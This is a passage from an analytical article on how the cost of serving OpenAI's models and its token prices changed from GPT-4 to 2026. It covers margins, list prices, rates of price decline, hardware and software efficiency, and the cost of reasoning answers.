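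The grading keeps the claim that memory bandwidth limits serving, citing reports that OpenAI's H100s reach only 10 to 20% of their computing capacity during decode. Those reports support the claim but not the original throughput figure of 12.6 tokens per second, which would use about 2% of an A100's peak 16-bit capacity. The corrected figure of 43 tokens per second would use nearly 8%.

### OpenAI's own margins

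Figures from inside OpenAI have since reached the press, though none is for GPT-4 alone. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the finances, reported the company's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. It was about 35% in January 2024, 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company hadn't released the figures and declined to comment further (Bergen, 2025, *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*).

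The compute margin covers ChatGPT subscriptions as well as the API. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so OpenAI's revenue per token depends on how much they use ChatGPT, and a heavy user can cost more to serve than the fee. The API also brought in too little revenue to move the average far. FutureSearch estimated that it accounted for $496 million of OpenAI's $3.4 billion in annual revenue in mid-2024. If the company-wide margin was then 45%, between the two figures reported for that year, a 75% margin on the API would imply a margin of about 40% on the rest of the business. That is entirely possible, but so is a much lower API margin, and the reported company-wide figures aren't enough to determine which is right.

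The rise in OpenAI's compute margin doesn't show that each token became cheaper to serve by the same amount, because a more expensive subscription raises the margin even if the hardware works exactly as before. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* attributes the rise to cheaper rented computing, better-optimised models and a more expensive subscription tier. FutureSearch credits a shift towards older, cheaper models and business contracts.

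Margins are far lower when they include the cost of serving free users. In 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's gross margin had fallen from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, below the company's forecast of 46%. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) show how this fits with a compute margin of 70%. OpenAI reportedly spent over $8 billion on serving in 2025, of which only about $4.5 billion was for paying users. Subtracting only the cost of paying users from revenue of $13.1 billion gives a margin of 66%.

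Sevilla and colleagues also estimated a gross margin of about 30% for August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. FutureSearch uses this in its grading as evidence that the newest models earned less than older ones. But the estimate covers all OpenAI's products in those months, including old models and free users, so it doesn't support that conclusion.

Audited accounts show a different trend. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, while cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. The gross margin therefore rose from 28% to 43%.

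| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute margin, paying users only | 35% in January, 52% at year's end | 70% in October |
| Gross margin reported by The Information | 40% | 33% |
| Gross margin from the audited accounts | 28% | 43% |

The two gross margins probably include different costs. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that in 2025 OpenAI began recording the cost of computing for free users under sales and marketing. Zitron's figures only partly support this. Sales and marketing spending grew fivefold, to $5.73 billion, but only $527 million of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing. Under cost of revenue, OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion, more than the $4.5 billion reported for serving paying users. Those payments may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue as well as server time.

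OpenAI told its shareholders that it had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and a cost of revenue of $3.5 billion, mainly for running models, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). That is a gross margin of 39%, up from 33% a year earlier.

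## How far serving costs fell after 2023

OpenAI's prices changed along with its costs, so its margins don't show how far its costs fell. Claims that AI became tens or hundreds of times cheaper after 2023 are also hard to compare. Some refer to the list price of OpenAI's main model, and others to the price of any model as capable as GPT-4, the hardware cost of a token, or the cost of a finished answer. These changed at very different rates, and the cost of an answer often went up.

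### OpenAI's list prices

OpenAI apparently never changed the price of GPT-4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed it at the launch prices. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the launch version and 23 October 2026 for the last remaining version. Despite the unchanged price, GPT-4 almost certainly became cheaper to serve, because chips and software improved a great deal in the three and a half years after its launch.

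Developers paid less only if they switched to a newer model:

| Model | Date of price | Input, per 1,000 tokens | Output, per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (8k) | March 2023 | $0.03 ($30 per million) | $0.06 ($60 per million) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $0.01 ($10) | $0.03 ($30) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $0.005 ($5) | $0.015 ($15) |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | $0.0025 ($2.50) | $0.01 ($10) |
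| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $0.00125 ($1.25) | $0.01 ($10) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $0.005 ($5) | $0.03 ($30) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $0.01 ($10) | $0.05 ($50) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $0.008 ($8) | $0.04 ($40) |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the input price fell 24-fold and the output price sixfold. Prices then rose, with GPT-6 Astra costing eight times as much as GPT-5 for input and five times as much for output. On OpenAI's *Flagship models* list of November 2026, the output price of GPT-6.2 Astra is only a third below that of GPT-4.

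*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a similar pattern across the industry. The prices of mid-priced models halved about every 1.55 years, while those of flagship models showed no steady trend. However, Du sorts models by price, so a flagship as cheap as GPT-5 counts as mid-priced, which hides some of the decline in flagship prices.

OpenAI's price range has also widened. GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model apart from GPT-5 nano, which shuts down on 11 December 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens (1/300 of GPT-4's price) and $0.50 per million output tokens (1/120). At the expensive end of the September list, GPT-5.5 Pro cost $30 per million input tokens, the same as GPT-4, and $180 per million output tokens, three times as much as GPT-4.

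A single model can have several prices too. A million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $25 if the customer lets OpenAI process them in bulk, $50 at normal speed and $300 in the "Ultrafast" mode. This twelvefold spread would be expected if fewer requests can share the hardware at higher speeds. OpenAI also charges less for cached input, meaning text whose KV cache it has kept from an earlier request, so it can skip prefill. Cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra costs a twentieth of the normal input price, a discount OpenAI didn't offer for GPT-4.

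### Altman's 150-fold drop

In May 2024, GPT-4o's list price per token was a sixth of GPT-4's for input and a quarter for output. After the August price cut, it was a twelfth for input and a sixth for output. The largest drop is 24-fold, measured from the 32k version of GPT-4, which cost twice as much. These prices don't support the February 2025 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the price per token "dropped about 150x" between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024 (quoted in Willison 2025).

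The figure does fit GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024 at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, which were 200 and 100 times lower than GPT-4's prices. A 2024 newsletter, *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, averaged input and output prices by assuming that 80% of tokens are input. By that method, the price per million tokens was $36 for GPT-4 and $0.24 for GPT-4o mini, 150 times less. The price for GPT-4o was $4, nine times less than GPT-4's.

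OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, also seems to have confused GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini. According to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026), Taylor put GPT-4o's output price at 60 cents per million tokens. That was GPT-4o mini's price, while GPT-4o cost $10.

Altman's number is easier to defend as a claim about the price of a given level of ability. In Epoch AI's price and test data, GPT-4o mini equals or beats GPT-4 on science questions, hard mathematics, coding and human preference, but not on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A buyer who didn't need that knowledge could get GPT-4's abilities for roughly 1/150 of the price after 16 months, a fall of about 43-fold a year. In the same passage, Altman gave a general rule that prices fall tenfold a year.

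### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI measured this rate more systematically in March 2025. It picked a test score, such as GPT-4's, and, among the models that reached it, kept each one that was cheaper than all earlier ones. It then fitted a constant yearly rate of decline to their prices, counting three input tokens for every output token. It repeated this for many scores across six tests, leaving out reasoning models.

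The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year. Across all tests and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

The 40-fold rate depends partly on the fitted line, which starts higher and ends lower than the actual prices. Those prices fell from $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $0.12 for Phi 4, a small Microsoft model released in December 2024. That is a 312-fold drop in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year.

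The estimated decline depends even more on the choice of test. By Epoch AI's fitted prices, the price of matching GPT-4's score on MMLU fell about 16-fold a year, but the price of matching its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, fell nearly 80-fold a year. GPT-4 scored only 33% on GPQA, a four-choice test on which guessing gets 25%, so even a modest model could match it. Epoch AI also warns that developers may have trained models on test questions, which would make cheap models look better than they are.

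Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a much slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They calculated the cost of running an entire test by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. They estimated how the cost of achieving a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

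| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software result rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no decline at all.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they cover a later period, and they include far more models. The extra tokens are a good explanation, because Epoch AI excluded reasoning models. The later period is a weaker explanation. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast at first, but Epoch AI's median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when it dropped all data from before 2024. If the decline slowed, most of the slowdown must have come after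 Epoch AI's data end in February 2025.

How fast costs fell also depended on the level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues combined all levels in one estimate, but when they separated them, the cost of achieving the highest GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year and the cost of the lowest only 1.7-fold. GPT-4's score is near the bottom of that scale. Models at that level were already very cheap by mid-2024, and their cost probably had little further to fall.

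Gundlach and colleagues' results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most useful for estimating costs. Hosting companies compete to serve these models, so prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA and AIME. They attribute a factor of about 1.4 to cheaper hardware and the remaining factor of three to better algorithms, which here include everything other than hardware, such as better training data and serving software.

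### The hardware cost of a token

Outsiders can't run OpenAI's models on their own chips, but they can run open-weight ones. SemiAnalysis does this continuously in a project called InferenceX. One of its test models is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025 that is considerably more capable than the original GPT-4. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares H100s with the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which fast links join 72 GPUs of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. Here are its figures beside SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate for GPT-4:

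| | GPT-4, A100 | DeepSeek R1, H100 | DeepSeek R1, GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 tokens | $0.0049 ($4.90 per million) | $0.00059 ($0.59) | $0.000082 ($0.082) |
| Basis | outside estimate | measured speed | measured speed |
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion | 671 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion | 37 billion | 37 billion |
| Input tokens per output token | not stated | 8 | 8 |
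| Tokens per second for each user | not stated | 54 | 54 |
| Cost of a GPU-hour | probably $1, rented | $1.17, owned | $1.86, owned |

Taken at face value, the cost fell 8-fold on H100s and 60-fold on GB200s. But the three figures aren't measuring the same thing.

The 8-fold drop in serving cost on H100s comes almost entirely from the difference in active parameters. GPT-4 supposedly had 7.6 times as many as DeepSeek R1, so the two models cost nearly the same to serve per active parameter.

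The mix of input and output tokens could also change the result greatly. SemiAnalysis divides the cost of DeepSeek R1 among all tokens, and eight out of nine are input, which is cheaper to process. If the GPT-4 figure of $4.90 covers output tokens only, it should be compared with R1's cost per million output tokens, including the cost of their input. That is $5.31 on H100s, slightly more than GPT-4's, and $0.74 on GB200s. FutureSearch's estimate for GPT-4 is easier to compare with R1's cost because it assumed a similar mix, with nine input tokens per output token. With the chips kept busy, the estimate was $3.60 per million input and output tokens combined, which is 6 times R1's cost on H100s and 44 times its cost on GB200s when measured the same way.

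Owning chips is cheaper than renting them because rental prices include the provider's profit. At the $2 an hour that Patel and Wong assumed for a rented H100, DeepSeek R1 would cost about $1 per million tokens, a fivefold drop from GPT-4.

The difference in speed has the opposite effect. Users timed GPT-4 at 12 to 13 tokens per second in 2023, a quarter of the speed in the InferenceX comparison. Faster answers require smaller batches, which raise the cost per token. When SemiAnalysis raised the speed from 54 to 100 tokens per second, the cost on H100s nearly quadrupled to $2.18, while on GB200s it rose only to $0.11. At GPT-4's 2023 speed, DeepSeek R1 would therefore cost less to serve than the table shows, particularly on H100s.

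There is good evidence that hardware cost fell substantially on the newest racks. On H100s, the evidence is consistent with anything from no fall to a more than eightfold fall.

### Why tokens became cheaper

Smaller models are probably the most important reason serving costs fell, because better training has let them do what once took large ones. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its models shrank. FutureSearch assumed large savings for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but it may have inferred them only from the models' prices.

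Providers also store numbers less precisely, which reduces memory traffic and, on chips built for it, speeds up arithmetic. H100s support 8-bit numbers in hardware, and Blackwell chips also support 4-bit ones. *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), reports that using 4 bits nearly doubled throughput on the GB300, a later Blackwell chip.

The same article shows how much throughput depends on serving software. On B300 Blackwell chips, DeepSeek R1 produced about 1,000 tokens per second per GPU with basic software. Spreading the experts over many GPUs and running prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs raised that to about 8,000. The first change lets each GPU read only a few experts and use each for many requests, and the second keeps prefill and decode from delaying each other. Adding multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which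 the model drafts its own tokens, raised throughput to about 14,000. This 14-fold gain compares good software with poor software on the same type of chip. It doesn't measure how much OpenAI improved, because OpenAI's 2023 system may already have used some of these techniques.

Newer chips lowered the cost per token once companies could get them. With the best available software on each, a GB300 rack produces about 17 times as many tokens per GPU as H100s do at 8 bits and costs about 70% more per GPU, so each token costs about a tenth as much. Part of the gain comes from the rack's fast links, which let operators spread the model's experts over 72 GPUs instead of eight. The hardware and software gains therefore overlap, and multiplying 17 by 14 would count some of the improvement twice.

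NVIDIA announced the two chips about three years apart, so a tenfold gain is just over twofold a year. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a slower hardware gain of 1.4-fold a year. As providers move to Blackwell, anyone using the Gundlach method will therefore count some of the gain from chips as progress in algorithms.

Cheaper GPU-hours contributed little to the fall in serving costs. An hour on a GB200 costs its owner more than an hour on an A100 cost to rent in 2023, but the GB200 produces enough extra tokens to make each one cheaper. Nishball and colleagues report that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose 40% between October 2025 and the spring of 2026.

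Competition can lower prices without lowering costs. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the cut to better efficiency, but also points to pressure from cheap Chinese models. Costs are unlikely to have fallen fivefold in three weeks, so OpenAI probably accepted a lower margin or passed on savings it already had.

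Outsiders often cannot determine why a developer cut its prices. In June 2025 OpenAI reduced the input price of o3, a reasoning model, from $10 to $2 per million tokens. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who credited the engineers who optimised its serving. That may well be true, but OpenAI published no costs to confirm it.

### The cost of an answer

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. Developers pay for those tokens as output, so an answer can cost more even when the cost per token is lower.

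At current prices, counting only output tokens, an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra costs more than one from GPT-4 did if it uses more than one and a half times as many tokens. For GPT-6 Luna, the threshold is 120 times as many.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Only five to seven models set the records on each test, so the exact rates are uncertain. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

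Buyers don't have to use the best model, but it can save them money if cheaper models would need several attempts at the same task. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. If so, its cost per finished task may be lower than buyers would expect from its price per token.

Agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use even more tokens. Most of these are text the model has already processed, so they qualify for the cached price. Nishball and colleagues estimate that SemiAnalysis pays an average of $0.99 per million tokens for agent work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, whose list prices are $5 for input and $25 for output. But the firm uses nearly 5 billion tokens per employee each month, which would cost almost $5,000 at that rate.

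OpenAI's finances don't show whether longer answers used up the savings from cheaper tokens. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a gross margin of about 30% for the GPT-5 period (90% interval: 25% to 45%), based on revenue of $6.1 billion and computing costs of $4.3 billion. But they derived most of the computing cost from OpenAI's reported 33% margin for the whole of 2025, dividing the year's cost in proportion to revenue, so their estimate would have been close to 33% whatever GPT-5 cost to serve.
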